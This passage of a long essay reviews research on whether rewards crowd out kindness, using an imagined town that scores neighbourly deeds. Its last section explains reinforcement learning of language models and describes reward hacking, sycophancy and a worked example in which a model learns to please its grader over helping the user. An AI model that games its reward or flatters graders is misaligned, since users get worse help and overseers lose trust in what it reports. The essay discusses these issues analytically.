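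The unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for those paid 1 per cent and 219 for those paid 10 per cent. A small payment seemed to be worse than none, and a payment ten times as large made up most of the loss but not all of it.

The statistical support for this was weak. If a 1 per cent payment made no difference, a gap this large between the pairs on 1 per cent and the unpaid pairs would still appear about one time in ten. Much of the gap came from pupils who hardly tried. Nine of the 30 pairs on 1 per cent collected nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs. When Gneezy and Rustichini left out every pair that collected less than 100 shekels, the averages were 282 for unpaid pairs and 247 for those on 1 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. But the ten best unpaid pairs collected 439 on average and the ten best on 1 per cent only 316, so some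 keen pupils may have made less effort too.

The 1 per cent payment was also tiny. Each pair had receipts for 500 shekels of donations, so the two pupils could earn at most five shekels between them, or less than $1.50. Gneezy and Rustichini also gave university students a 50-question quiz. Students who earned nothing extra for correct answers got 28.4 right on average, those who earned a tenth of a shekel for each got 23.1, and those who earned a whole shekel got 34.7. So a large enough payment improved quiz scores, but even pupils offered 10 per cent didn't collect more than those offered nothing. Perhaps the pupils already had a good reason to collect donations, while the students had little reason to care about the quiz.

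People who design rewards may not expect them to reduce the good that is done. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 25 other students a share of what one pair had collected. Nineteen chose a pair paid 1 per cent of what it collected over an unpaid pair, even though this choice cost them a fifth of their share.

Researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel later repeated the study with 245 pairs, in *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024). They told the pupils explicitly that the researchers were paying, so that nobody would feel their share came out of the charity's money. They also corrected a weakness in the original design, in which the unpaid pairs had heard a talk about the cause and expected publicity, both of which can motivate people. In the new study, one group received this kind of encouragement and another collected with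 no added incentive.

The pairs on 1 per cent again collected less than those with no incentive, which makes the original finding much more credible. But the pairs given encouragement and public recognition collected more than both the paid pairs and those with no incentive. This makes it hard to predict the effect of the town's scheme. Five points for a visit may be worth very little money, which could discourage people, but publishing their totals also gives them a kind of recognition, which could encourage them. Taken at face value, the result favours keeping the recognition and dropping the discount.

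### Neighbours of a nuclear waste site

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste facility in their own community. About half said yes, but only about a quarter did when the question included an offer of compensation. This effect is much larger than the one in the charity collection, and it is the obvious evidence for Sandel's claim that payment can displace a sense of civic duty.

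But the offer may have changed people's beliefs about the site as well as their sense of duty. A resident might reason that nobody pays people to live beside something harmless. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017) reports a similar result from a large randomised survey in Germany. Offering residents money personally made them less willing to accept new power lines, while offering it to their community made no difference. The study suggests both that money crowds out the wish to support the project and that it alerts people to possible harm. If the second explanation is right, the residents are as public-spirited as before but more worried. The town's points probably carry no such warning, though someone might take a reward for visiting the old man as a sign that something is wrong with him.

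*Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, a more recent randomised choice experiment, is more encouraging about payment. It found that combining a local referendum with economic incentives might overcome opposition to a site. This supports the suggestion that a government can hold a local debate and also pay. In all these studies, however, people answered questions without having to live beside the waste afterwards.

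### Blood drives

*Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) surveyed the research and found compelling evidence of both crowding out and crowding in. Field studies since then have mostly been more favorable to rewards.

IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review by the economist Nicola Lacetera, concentrates on blood donation. Studies in several countries found that T-shirts, gift cards and time off work all increased the supply of blood. These rewards did not attract a larger share of unsuitable donors, which Titmuss had feared payment would do. One likely reason is that organisers such as the American Red Cross usually give small rewards to everyone who turns up, including people who can't donate, so nobody has to lie about their health to get one.

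The review also covers what happens after a reward ends, which the experiments with toddlers tried to measure on a small scale. Blood donors gave no less after an incentive ended than before it started. Teachers in rural India missed fewer days both while their schools monitored and rewarded attendance and afterwards. If the town's points worked the same way, the old man would still get his groceries after the council closed the scheme.

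Lacetera thinks the conflicting findings are mostly due to method. Most of the studies that found damage asked people what they would do, or observed people who knew they were in a study. Anyone who thinks it shameful to help for money is likely to deny that money would move them. The studies that found benefits recorded what people did when they didn't know researchers were watching. This difference is a good reason to be cautious about the Swiss and German surveys, but it doesn't explain the results for the parents or the pupils, because Gneezy and Rustichini measured what they did.

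The form of the reward may be a better explanation. A donor who receives a T-shirt for turning up can take it as a thank-you, and Lacetera notes that donors in most of the successful studies were already used to such gifts. Five points per visit is a tariff, like the day-care centres' set price for each late arrival and the charity collection's set percentage of each donation. The town could follow the blood drives more closely by giving a small present to everyone who comes to a volunteers' meeting, whether or not they go on to visit anyone.

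The field studies also mostly examined one-time rewards. A score that builds up over years rewards people repeatedly, and Lacetera says researchers still need to find out what happens when organisations offer repeated rewards.

The result also depends on how much people already want to help. *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* reports three experiments with 2,203 adults and a fundraising campaign among 22,468 alumni. Making an incentive more prominent worked better with people who had little motivation to help than with people who had a lot, apparently because it drew their attention to what they would gain. The council should therefore send its leaflet about points to the man who has never helped anyone, and would gain little by sending one to the woman.

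### Payments for conservation

Governments and charities sometimes pay landowners and farmers to leave trees standing or use less water. Critics worry that people will stop conserving when the payments end, even if they used to do it for nothing. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled experiments with 2,894 people who use natural resources. These people made 44,540 decisions in total. Payments increased conservation while they lasted, and the experiments showed no sign, on average, that they had crowded out conservation after they ended.

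Vorlaufer and colleagues also compared cases where conservation benefited the local users with cases where it benefited other people. Payments increased conservation more when the users themselves benefited, but the researchers found no evidence of a systematic difference in crowding out after payments stopped. If payment mainly damaged people's concern for others, one would expect more lasting damage when others received the benefit. The lack of such evidence counts somewhat, though indirectly, against the idea that altruism is especially fragile.

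Researchers ran these laboratory-style experiments where the participants lived, and each person made about 15 decisions on average. Vorlaufer and colleagues warn that problems with the experiments' validity leave it unclear how far the findings apply elsewhere. Even if rewards did no damage on average, they could have made some people less willing to conserve and others more willing. For a town that already has many volunteers, the people who become less willing matter more than the average.

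### The average effect of financial incentives

Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies. The studies measured how money affected school grades, games, work and prosocial behaviour such as giving blood. To compare such different outcomes, Cala and colleagues converted each estimate to a partial correlation. This is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely an incentive and an outcome move together, after allowing for whatever else the study took into account. The formula is

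r = t / √(t² + df)

where t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of its imprecision, and df is the number of degrees of freedom, which in a large study is close to the number of observations.

The average was 0.046, and for prosocial behaviour it was 0.035. By the usual guidelines for economics, both are negligible. They are probably also too high because of publication bias, the tendency for some results to reach print more easily than others. An imprecise study needs a large effect to be statistically significant. So if researchers and journals prefer significant results, the least precise studies will report the largest effects. Cala and colleagues fitted a line to the data:

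estimate = a + b × standard error

Here b measures the bias, and a is the effect that a perfectly precise study should find. Estimates of a ranged from 0.014 to 0.035, depending on the weighting of the studies, and most of the more elaborate methods gave about 0.02. One of those methods implied that significant positive results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

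After the correction, the effect in field experiments was zero or tiny across tasks, rewards and participants. In laboratory experiments it was about 0.07, which is still very small. This is a problem for economists who expect money to improve performance, but it doesn't show that Titmuss was right either, because the corrected average isn't clearly below zero.

When few people do a deed, a reward can also produce a useful increase even if the correlation is tiny. Suppose a town offers points to half its residents, chosen at random, and 1.5 per cent of them visit someone, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. The offer has increased visiting by half, but the correlation between receiving it and visiting is only about 0.02. If half the residents already visited someone, the same correlation would mean a rise from 50 to about 52 per cent. Giving blood is rare, so a low average correlation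 is compatible with the finding that rewards bring noticeably more people to a blood drive.

All 1,568 estimates measure performance. Cala and colleagues excluded psychology journals, where most of the research on motivation appears, and note that most psychological meta-analyses examine intrinsic motivation instead of performance. Their result is therefore good evidence of how much a council should expect to get for its money, but it is not evidence about what happens to its residents' motives.

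### Good deeds that move

Some of an increase in rewarded deeds may come from people doing fewer unrewarded ones. Economists call this substitution, and it can happen without anyone becoming less kind, because people have limited time, money and blood to give.

The clearest evidence comes from American Red Cross blood drives in northern Ohio. Only some of the drives offered rewards at any one time, so researchers could also see what happened at nearby drives without rewards. According to Lacetera's review, donations rose at the drives with rewards, but part of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive that offered none. Donors also shifted their donations to times when rewards were available.

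Suppose a gift card raises attendance at one drive from 100 donors to 120, while attendance at another across town falls from 100 to 92. Someone who looks only at the first drive will report a 20 per cent increase, but total attendance at the two drives has risen from 200 to 212, an increase of 6 per cent.

Substitution between causes is harder to measure. In the summer of 2014, people poured iced water over their heads on video and challenged their friends to do the same or give $100 to a charity for the disease ALS. American donations to the charity reached $100 million in two months, about 3,500 per cent more than in the same months of 2013. Critics asked how much of this money would otherwise have gone to other charities. No one knows, but Lacetera cites a survey by the non-profit Giving What We Can, in which donors said that about half of what they gave to one cause would otherwise have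 gone to others. This is only a rough guide, because people are not very good at saying what they would have done.

The town could have the same problem. Suppose the woman also used to drive another neighbour to hospital appointments, and the scoring table doesn't mention lifts. If she now spends her one free morning on a second visit, the neighbour has to take the bus, but the council records only the extra visit. People may also feel that a good deed entitles them to do less good later, which psychologists call moral self-licensing. Lacetera suggests that rewards could make this worse. A resident with 260 points, for example, may feel she has done her share for the year.

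Rewards can be useful even when they only shift good deeds from one time or recipient to another. A blood service may want donors to come in the weeks when stocks are low. If five people visit a charming old man and none visits his bad-tempered neighbour, a town might reasonably award points only for visiting the neighbour. The total number of visits might not change, but more people would be looked after.

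Researchers know much less about substitution, where rewards draw people away from other good deeds, than about the direct effect of rewards. Lacetera says that the studies with positive results found little sign of substitution, but that too few studies have looked for it. Measuring it requires records of several activities, only some of them rewarded. A scoring system tends to record only what it scores, so a council could run one for years without finding out which unrewarded good deeds residents had stopped doing.

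Rewards also go to people who would have done the deed for nothing, which raises the cost of each additional deed. If 90 of the 100 people claiming points were already visiting, the council pays for 100 visitors to gain ten, and the overall gain is smaller if some of those ten used to help elsewhere. Even so, most of the incentives that Lacetera reviews were cheap enough to be worthwhile. A likely exception was Italy's offer of a full day's paid leave to blood donors, which the central government funded.

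### What a rise in good deeds leaves open

The town's scheme is most likely to increase kindness on streets where nobody visits anyone, provided the points are worth having or people take them as thanks. It is most likely to reduce kindness if it offers keen volunteers a trivial sum for each visit. Gneezy adds in *When and Why Incentives (Don’t) Work to Modify Behavior* that an incentive can work in the short term and still weaken people's own motives, so total kindness may rise for as long as the council keeps paying. Where the same few people do most of the helping, they are likely to offset much of any increase in scored deeds by doing fewer unscored ones.

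These findings weaken the case against scoring for anyone who relied on Titmuss's prediction, but they have much less bearing on whether there is a distinct harm. Imagine that a hundred people in a town visit their neighbours out of concern. The council introduces points, and thirty more people start visiting for the discount. In one version, the original hundred care as much as before. In another, they have all stopped caring and come for the discount too. Visits rise by 30 per cent in both versions, and an economist with perfect records of who visited whom would find no difference between them. Atiq would say that a hundred people have been harmed in the second version, while a defender of the reductive view would say that nothing has gone wrong.

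A fall in good deeds would be just as hard to interpret. The parents in Haifa may have respected the teachers as much as ever and learned only that being late cost little. The closest thing to evidence about motives as well as deeds comes from the blood donors who kept giving after the rewards ended, though some may have continued out of habit.

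## Evidence on whether others can still recognise generosity

Points may also make it harder for residents to tell which of their neighbours are kind. Similarly, Eisenberg thought a niece could no longer take a promise as a sign of affection if a court would enforce it. Economists have worked out when a reward should have this effect, and psychologists have tested how people judge those who benefit from helping others.

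### What a reward does to a signal

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, built a model in which people care about helping, about rewards and about what others think of them. Each person chooses the amount of help that gives the highest value of

(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + μ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y·E(v_y | a, y)

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is how much she helps, such as the number of visits she makes in a month.
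- y is the reward for each unit of help.
- v_a is how much she values helping, and v_y is how much she values money or whatever else the reward consists of.
- C(a) is what the help costs her in time and effort.
- E(v_a | a, y) is other people's best estimate of v_a when they know how much she helps and what the reward is. E(v_y | a, y) is their estimate of v_y.
- μ_a is how much she gains from looking generous, and μ_y is how much she loses by looking greedy. Both increase with the visibility of what she does.

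The model's v_a includes the pleasure of giving as well as concern for the cause, so it is wider than altruism.

The reward makes each visit more worthwhile, which is the effect economists usually study, but it also changes what other people can infer from a visit. Without a reward, residents differ only in how much they value helping (v_a), so someone who helps a lot must value it a lot. With a reward, a frequent visitor may be unusually kind or unusually keen on a lower heating bill.

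Bénabou and Tirole calculate how much credit she loses. Suppose v_a and v_y both follow bell curves and are unrelated. If someone helps more than people expected, they attribute a share ρ of the surprise to her concern and the rest to her liking for the reward:

ρ = 1 / (1 + y²σ_y²/σ_a²)

σ_a and σ_y are the standard deviations of v_a and v_y among residents. If the two are equal, ρ is 1 without a reward, 1/2 when y is 1, and 1/5 when y is 2.

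This can reduce the total amount of help. If nobody minds looking greedy and the cost of helping is a²/2, the average resident's help equals the average v_a, plus y times the average v_y, plus μ_a·ρ. If those averages are 4 and 1, and μ_a is 4, the average resident provides 8 units of help without a reward, 7 with a reward of 1, 6.8 with a reward of 2, and 8.2 with a reward of 4. If people do mind looking greedy, and differ much more in how they value money than in how they value the task, even a tiny reward can sharply reduce help. That is one possible explanation for why the Israeli pupils collected less for charity when they earned 1 per cent.

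In these calculations, v_a, which represents how much people care, stays the same. People help less because helping no longer makes them look as good. So if this model explains why a reward backfired, the reward crowded out a wish to look generous rather than altruism. Some experiments that seem to show rewards weakening people's concern for others may have measured this effect instead.

### A hundred residents

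A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows the effect on the neighbours. Suppose a town has 100 residents, 40 of them altruists. Without points, 30 altruists and 6 others help someone. With points, 36 altruists and 42 others do.

| | Without points | With points |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists who help | 30 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Others who help | 6 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| All helpers | 36 | 78 |
| Chance that a helper is an altruist | 83% | 46% |
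| Chance that a non-helper is an altruist | 16% | 18% |

Scoring has more than doubled the number of helpers without making anyone less altruistic, and six more altruists have started to help. But before scoring, a housebound man visited by a stranger would usually have been right to assume that she cared, and now he would be wrong slightly more often than right.

The points also shift esteem from altruists to everyone else. If residents judge each person only by whether they help, their estimate of the chance that a person is an altruist falls from 66 to 43 per cent for the average altruist and rises from 22 to 38 per cent for the average non-altruist. The average across the whole town stays at 40 per cent, because 40 of the 100 residents are altruists either way. The points therefore make residents' judgements less accurate without lowering average esteem, and most residents look better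 than before.

These figures assume that people know nothing else about the helper, so they don't apply to the woman and her neighbour.

### Rewards in public and in private

If people help partly to look good, a reward should work less well when others can see both the help and the reward. Economists tested this on 161 Princeton undergraduates, who alternately pressed two keys for up to five minutes to earn money for a charity. Some students worked anonymously. Others had to tell everyone in the room afterwards how much they had raised and whether they had earned anything for themselves. In each group, some students also earned for themselves the same amount they raised for the charity.

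Students who worked anonymously for the American Red Cross pressed 517 pairs of keys on average without pay and 737 with pay. Those who worked publicly pressed 900 pairs without pay and 814 with pay. The fall from 900 to 814 could easily be chance, but the difference between pay's effects in public and in private probably isn't. The public group had room to press more, because 26 other students who could earn a large bonus averaged 1,290 pairs.

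The economists got similar results at a university gym, where 151 people cycled to raise money. Pay raised the average distance by about half a mile among people who cycled in a private room, but not among those who cycled in full view of other gym users. This evidence is weaker because the economists paid everyone in the later weeks of the campaign and nobody in the earlier ones, so the paid and unpaid cyclists may have differed in other ways.

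Bénabou and Tirole describe a study by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson that found a much larger effect. Mellström and Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52 per cent of the women and 28 per cent of the men agreed. With an offer of about $7, the share fell to 30 per cent among women and rose to 37 per cent among men. When people could pass the money on to a cancer charity, 53 per cent of women and 33 per cent of men agreed.

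Bénabou and Tirole suggest this is because women care more about seeming compassionate, both to others and to themselves. That fits all three results, but the study had only about 40 people of each sex in each condition, and these figures don't directly measure concern about image. The women might also have disliked the idea of selling blood, regardless of how it made them look.

The charity option suggests that the town could let visitors give away their discount. But Bénabou and Tirole warn that this may not always work. If people differ in how much they care about their image, publicly refusing a reward can look like showing off, and some people will accept the reward to avoid this. The same suspicion of showing off limits what a council can achieve by publishing a list of its kindest residents.

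### When helpers look worse than people who don't help

The key-pressing experiment shows that people behave as if a reward will reduce the credit they get. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, asked observers directly for their judgements. In the first of four experiments, 162 adults read about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace because he wants to go out with her. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and another that she worked at a coffee shop. On a scale from 1 to 9, the shelter group rated his morality at 4.75 and the coffee shop group at 5.62. A third group read both stories, rated him about equally moral in each, and said that he did more good at the shelter.

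The effect also influenced choices. In the second experiment, 93 people imagined hiring a fundraiser, and one candidate would raise more money but also keep more for himself. People running an imaginary charity gave up about $173,000 of extra funds on average before they would hire him, compared with $59,000 for people running an imaginary company. If real charities behave like this, their dislike of mixed motives leaves less money for people in need.

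Newman and Cain think this happens because of what people compare the helper with. When someone gains from doing good, observers imagine him doing the same good for nothing, but when he is merely selfish, it doesn't occur to observers that he might have given to charity. In their third experiment, 145 people judged a businessman who wanted a better reputation. They rated him at 5.70 if he gave millions to charity and 6.34 if he spent the money on advertising, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. When the story mentioned that he could have done the other thing, the ratings were 6.53 for charity and 5.49 for advertising.

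The fourth experiment used a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease. People rated Gap's morality at 7.12 if they read only about the donation, 5.93 if they also read that it kept the other half, and 6.91 if they then read that it didn't have to give anything. People who had read nothing about the campaign rated it 5.86. So here the profit cancelled the credit for the donation without making Gap seem less moral than an ordinary company, though people liked it a little less.

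This suggests that some of the lost recognition is a mistake that a reminder can correct. If the council's leaflet said that nobody has to visit anyone and that most people don't, residents might think better of those who do, even when they earn points for it.

*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) tries to explain why people make these comparisons by arguing that they reserve praise, trust and status for those who sacrifice something to do good. Someone who seems to claim this admiration without making such a sacrifice looks like a cheat, and observers judge him more harshly than a person who never claimed it.

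Hafenbrädl repeated the shelter story with 798 people and got the same result, with ratings of 4.63 for the shelter and 5.33 for the coffee shop. In a new version, the man tells the woman at the start that he is only there because he wants to date her, and the ratings were 5.07 and 5.09. This fits the theory, though part of the gap closed because people thought less of the man at the coffee shop when he was frank, possibly because he announced his motive at a job interview.

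Another experiment, with 601 people, removed the admission. In its story, a resort owner who cares only about money cleans up a polluted beach because his guests demand it. His morality rating was 6.53 if he used the clean-up in his advertising and 6.98 if he told almost nobody. An owner who refurbished his kitchen instead was rated 7.15. People also thought the owner who advertised was the most deceptive of the three, though nothing in the story suggested his advertisements were untrue.

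On this account, an open scheme poses little risk to the woman's reputation. Everyone in the town knows about the points, so she isn't pretending to go for nothing, and people may give her less credit without condemning her. She would be in more trouble if the scheme were discreet and her neighbours admired her for a year before seeing the discount on her heating bill. But most of these experiments used short stories about strangers with openly selfish motives, so they don't establish how people judge a neighbour who has been kind for years and now also gets a discount.

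### Fundraisers whose pay was secret

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, observers discount a good deed because they know about the reward. Some experiments with fundraisers suggest that a reward can make people less convincing even when observers don't know about it. Association for Psychological Science's *Paying Do-Gooders Makes Them Less Persuasive* describes the first. Researchers recruited 36 people at an event for a breast cancer charity and filmed each one appealing for donations. Some were promised $1 for every $10 that their video brought in. Later, 243 other people each watched one video and decided how much of an extra $3 to give away. Those who watched a paid fundraiser gave less, although they did not know about the reward.

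Barasch, Small and Berman (2016), in *Financial Incentives and Fundraising*, report a similar experiment in which students from community service groups, some of them paid, recorded video appeals for charities of their own choice. Five people watched each video, 465 in all. They again gave less to the paid students' charities, and they rated those students as less sincere. The lower sincerity ratings accounted for at least part of the difference in donations.

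In a further experiment, the researchers promised to match whatever some fundraisers raised, with the extra money going to the charity. These fundraisers raised as much as unpaid ones and more than those who earned money for themselves. *When Payment Undermines the Pitch* concludes that an incentive does this damage only if it implies a selfish motive.

Viewers presumably picked up something in the fundraisers' voices or faces, but the researchers hadn't yet worked out what. The paid students may have cared just as much but felt awkward asking for money when they would take a cut. Which explanation is right matters less for the town. If points make the woman slightly stiff at the door, the old man may notice even if he has never heard of the scheme. He gets the same groceries but a slightly worse visit, and even a defender of the reductive view would count that, because it makes the deed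 itself less good. The council could avoid this through matching, by paying into a fund for housebound residents for every visit instead of lowering the visitor's bill.

### Acts that never looked purely generous

If a good deed was never a clear sign of generosity, rewarding it can't make that sign less clear. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2025) apply this argument to vaccination in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*. People get vaccinated to protect themselves as well as others, so vaccination alone doesn't show that someone is public-spirited. Kornhauser and colleagues therefore predicted that payment would not crowd out the motive to protect others, and their experiment found no crowding out.

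In line with the prediction, *Incentives to Vaccinate* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2024) found in a field experiment with 5,324 people that a guaranteed $20 increased the number who got vaccinated. But this is only the overall effect, and the payment could still have put some people off.

*Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports contrary evidence from an experiment with 513 adults who were hesitant about vaccination. One in seven said they would have a COVID-19 vaccine without an incentive but declined when asked to consider a payment. Mentioning the payment also lowered prosocial attitudes to vaccination by 10 percentage points and belief that the vaccine was safe by 9. People may have taken the money as a warning, as residents may have done when power companies offered them compensation. That would explain the refusals even if accepting the money did no harm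 to anyone's image, so the study doesn't refute the signalling argument. It does show that crowding out can happen even when motives are mixed.

If Kornhauser and colleagues are right, the town could score some good deeds without much harm to anyone's reputation. A man who clears snow from a path he shares with his neighbours obviously benefits too, so points would give people a second selfish explanation for what he did. Points would do more harm to the woman's reputation, because without them she had nothing obvious to gain from her visits.

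### Doubts about one's own motives

The woman may also find it harder to know why she goes. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people remember what they did better than what they felt, and so judge themselves partly by their past actions. Their formula then applies with her future self as the observer. In five years she will know that she visited every Saturday and took the points, but she may not remember whether she was worried about the old man on a given morning.

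Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang as evidence that people protect their opinion of themselves. When people could avoid learning how their choices would affect someone else, many who would otherwise have been generous chose not to know and then acted selfishly. They seem to have cared more about not seeing themselves as selfish than about the other person.

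People also seem to trust their own motives more than other people's. In an anonymous survey of about 1,300 people, which Bénabou and Tirole also cite, respondents said they cared a great deal about a car's environmental performance and very little about its status. They thought the reverse was true of their neighbours. If the woman is like them, she may still believe that she visits out of kindness long after her neighbours have started to wonder about her motives.

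She has better evidence than most people, because she visited for three years without a reward. If that comes to seem too long ago, she could leave the form blank for a few months and see whether she still goes. Her uncertainty doesn't affect the moral worth of her visits, but it may be unpleasant. If being able to think of herself as kind helped keep her going, she may visit less.

### Whether lost recognition is a distinct harm

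In the example of the 100 residents, scoring changes the number of good deeds, so the example doesn't compare towns with equal numbers of them. Suppose instead that the same 36 people help in both towns, with the same motives, and that 30 of them are altruists. Then 83 per cent of the helpers in each town are altruists, and someone who could read minds would trust the helpers equally in both.

However, people in the scored town can't see one another's motives, so they have reason to doubt even the visitors who care. As with Eisenberg's promises, the doubt remains even when deeds and motives are the same in both towns. The scored town has as much altruism as the other, but its residents have lost knowledge of one another and some of the trust that depends on it.

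The doubt might not last. If the office lost its records and everybody kept visiting, residents would learn that their neighbours were kinder than they had thought. A town can restore trust this way without changing anyone's character. Restoring it would be much harder if the points had destroyed people's concern.

Much of the value of knowing who is kind is practical. The old man wants to know whom he can trust with a door key and who would still come if the scheme closed. Misplaced suspicion can also make people less kind in return. *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, an economics paper, cites Orhun's finding that people repay a helpful act less generously when it is more likely to be strategic. But returned favours are themselves good deeds, so a defender of the reductive view already counts any fall in them.

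The remaining question is how the doubt feels to the people involved. It may sadden the old man to wonder whether his only regular visitor likes him, and the woman may be hurt to realise that he wonders. If so, both have suffered a distinct harm. This harm doesn't affect people who don't mind whether anyone recognises their kindness. Bénabou and Tirole note that people generally admire anonymous gifts most, but that fewer than one donation in a hundred is anonymous. Most donors are therefore at least willing for others to know about their gifts.

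The harm is probably slight between old friends and may be worst for kind people who arrive after the scheme has started. A young man who moves to the town and begins visiting the housebound because he worries about them will get his five points like everyone else. Unlike the woman, he has no history of visiting from before the scheme for his neighbours to judge him by, and if he turns the points down, some of them will think he is showing off.

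## What reward does in AI training and whether the human argument applies

AI developers also score helpful behaviour, on a far larger scale than any council. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, gets much of its manner from a stage of training in which its answers receive points. The human arguments about reward apply only in part here, because the points work differently in training. Some of the town's visitors go for the discount, but it doesn't follow that a model helps people for the sake of the points.

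### How a score changes a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which turn a piece of text into probabilities for what comes next. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters until the model predicts a vast quantity of human writing well. Reinforcement learning comes later:

1. The model gets a request and produces an answer, partly at random, according to its probabilities.
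2. A grader gives the answer a number, the reward signal.
3. The training program shifts the parameters so that answers with high scores become more likely and answers with low scores become less likely.
4. The process repeats over a very large number of requests.

The grader can be a person, but people are slow. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes alternatives, including formulas that experts write, models that learn to predict people's preferences, and AI systems that produce the ratings themselves.

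A simple version of step 3 changes each parameter θ by this rule:

new θ = θ + η·(r − b)·(d log p / dθ)

Here r is the reward, b is the average reward that r is compared with, p is the probability the model gave to the answer it produced, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the old man orders his groceries through an AI assistant and his usual bread is out of stock. The assistant can ask him what he would like or choose for him, and at first it is equally likely to do either. A single parameter sets the log-odds of asking. If the assistant asks and scores 1, with b at 0.5 and η at 1, the parameter rises by 0.25 and the chance of asking next time goes from 50 to 56 per cent. If it had chosen for him and scored 0, the change would have been the same.

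The model does not need to know its score for this procedure to work. The training rule uses the reward signal to change the model's parameters, and the signal need not appear in anything the model reads. A wage, by contrast, works only if the worker knows about it and wants the money. A developer could promise points for a good answer in the request, which would be much more like the town's leaflet, but training does not require such a promise.

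### Whether the reward becomes the goal

Yu and colleagues use the standard description, in which an agent aims for the policy π, or way of choosing actions, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

R is the reward for taking action a in situation s at time t, γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything that might happen. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever produced it and need not become something the system pursues, so the natural reading that the trained system wants reward is mistaken.

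Turner imagines someone who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Even if the robot later worked out that the button causes these changes, it would have no reason to seize the button, because its training has strengthened rubbish collecting, not button seeking. Turner would call the robot a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

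Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that seek it, just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's target is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects as much as reaching the target.

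This reply shows that reward seeking isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. The essay covers methods like the rule above, and Turner said at the time that pretraining might change the analysis. It does, because a pretrained model has already learned from a great deal of text about reward, including stories about AI systems that crave it. A model can therefore tend to reason about its score before reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen that tendency. Turner has since accepted this and now thinks reward seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still thinks ordinary training won't produce it by itself. Training on a wider range of tasks may also make reward seeking more likely. As the original essay noted, training on both mazes and sonnets strengthens a tendency that raises scores on both, while only the mazes strengthen skill at mazes.

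Models sometimes score highly in ways that defeat the purpose of a task, which researchers call reward hacking. This doesn't show that a model seeks the score, since it could have learned only the shortcut itself.

### A thousand episodes

Suppose a model has two internal tendencies, one towards helping the user and the other towards pleasing the grader. In 990 of 1,000 training episodes, both lead to the same answer, which scores 1. In the other ten, they lead to different answers, and the grader gives one answer a 1 and the other a 0. In eight of these, the grader mistakenly gives the 1 to the less helpful answer. In the remaining two, it correctly gives the 1 to the more helpful answer, and the answer aimed at pleasing it scores 0.

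| Episodes | Helping the user | Pleasing the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 990 where they agree | 990 | 990 |
| 8 where the grader errs | 0 | 8 |
| 2 where the grader is right | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 992 | 998 |

Training favours the second tendency, pleasing the grader, by only six points in a thousand, but a small lead can compound. In a simple model of learning, each round of 1,000 episodes multiplies the odds of the leading tendency by e^(0.1 × lead), which is about 1.8 for this lead. If pleasing the grader governed 10 per cent of answers at the start, it would govern 69 per cent after five rounds.

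A grader that erred in only two of the ten would reverse the totals and favour helping. But even a perfect grader would not guarantee a helpful motive. If the grader always preferred the most helpful answer and the model could predict its preferences perfectly, a tendency to give the preferred answer would produce the same output as real helpfulness in all 1,000 episodes, and both would score 1,000. Reward can separate two tendencies only where they lead to different outputs. Where the outputs are the same, the tendency that wins out depends on which was stronger after pretraining and which is easier to learn. As in the equal-deeds comparison, two models could give the same answers for different reasons.

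Graders do err in the way the example assumes. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes sycophancy, in which training that encourages models to agree with users' beliefs leads them to favor answers that appeal to evaluators over true ones. Even a careful grader can mislead a model. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they think will help them get it. A grader who believes that clarifying questions are usually useful may reward them everywhere, and the old man's assistant will then ask him about bread every week, even though he has already answered.

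### What an agent keeps when the reward ends

Toddlers rewarded with cubes for helping did so less once the cubes stopped. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studied how a learner might keep up good behaviour after the person who rewarded it has gone. It used simple simulated agents, not language models, which moved around a five-by-five grid containing three obstacles and a green square. An agent lost 0.045 points for each step forward and received 0.4 from a simulated caregiver whenever it reached the square. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary agent kept learning, but only from the penalty for moving, and soon stopped going to the square.

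Other agents had an extra network that learned from the caregiver's rewards to predict the reward for any action. Once the caregiver left, this network supplied the rewards, and these agents reached the square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed. The learning also carried over from grids with one obstacle to grids with five. But when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent went round in loops that raised its internal reward, and it reached the square less often.

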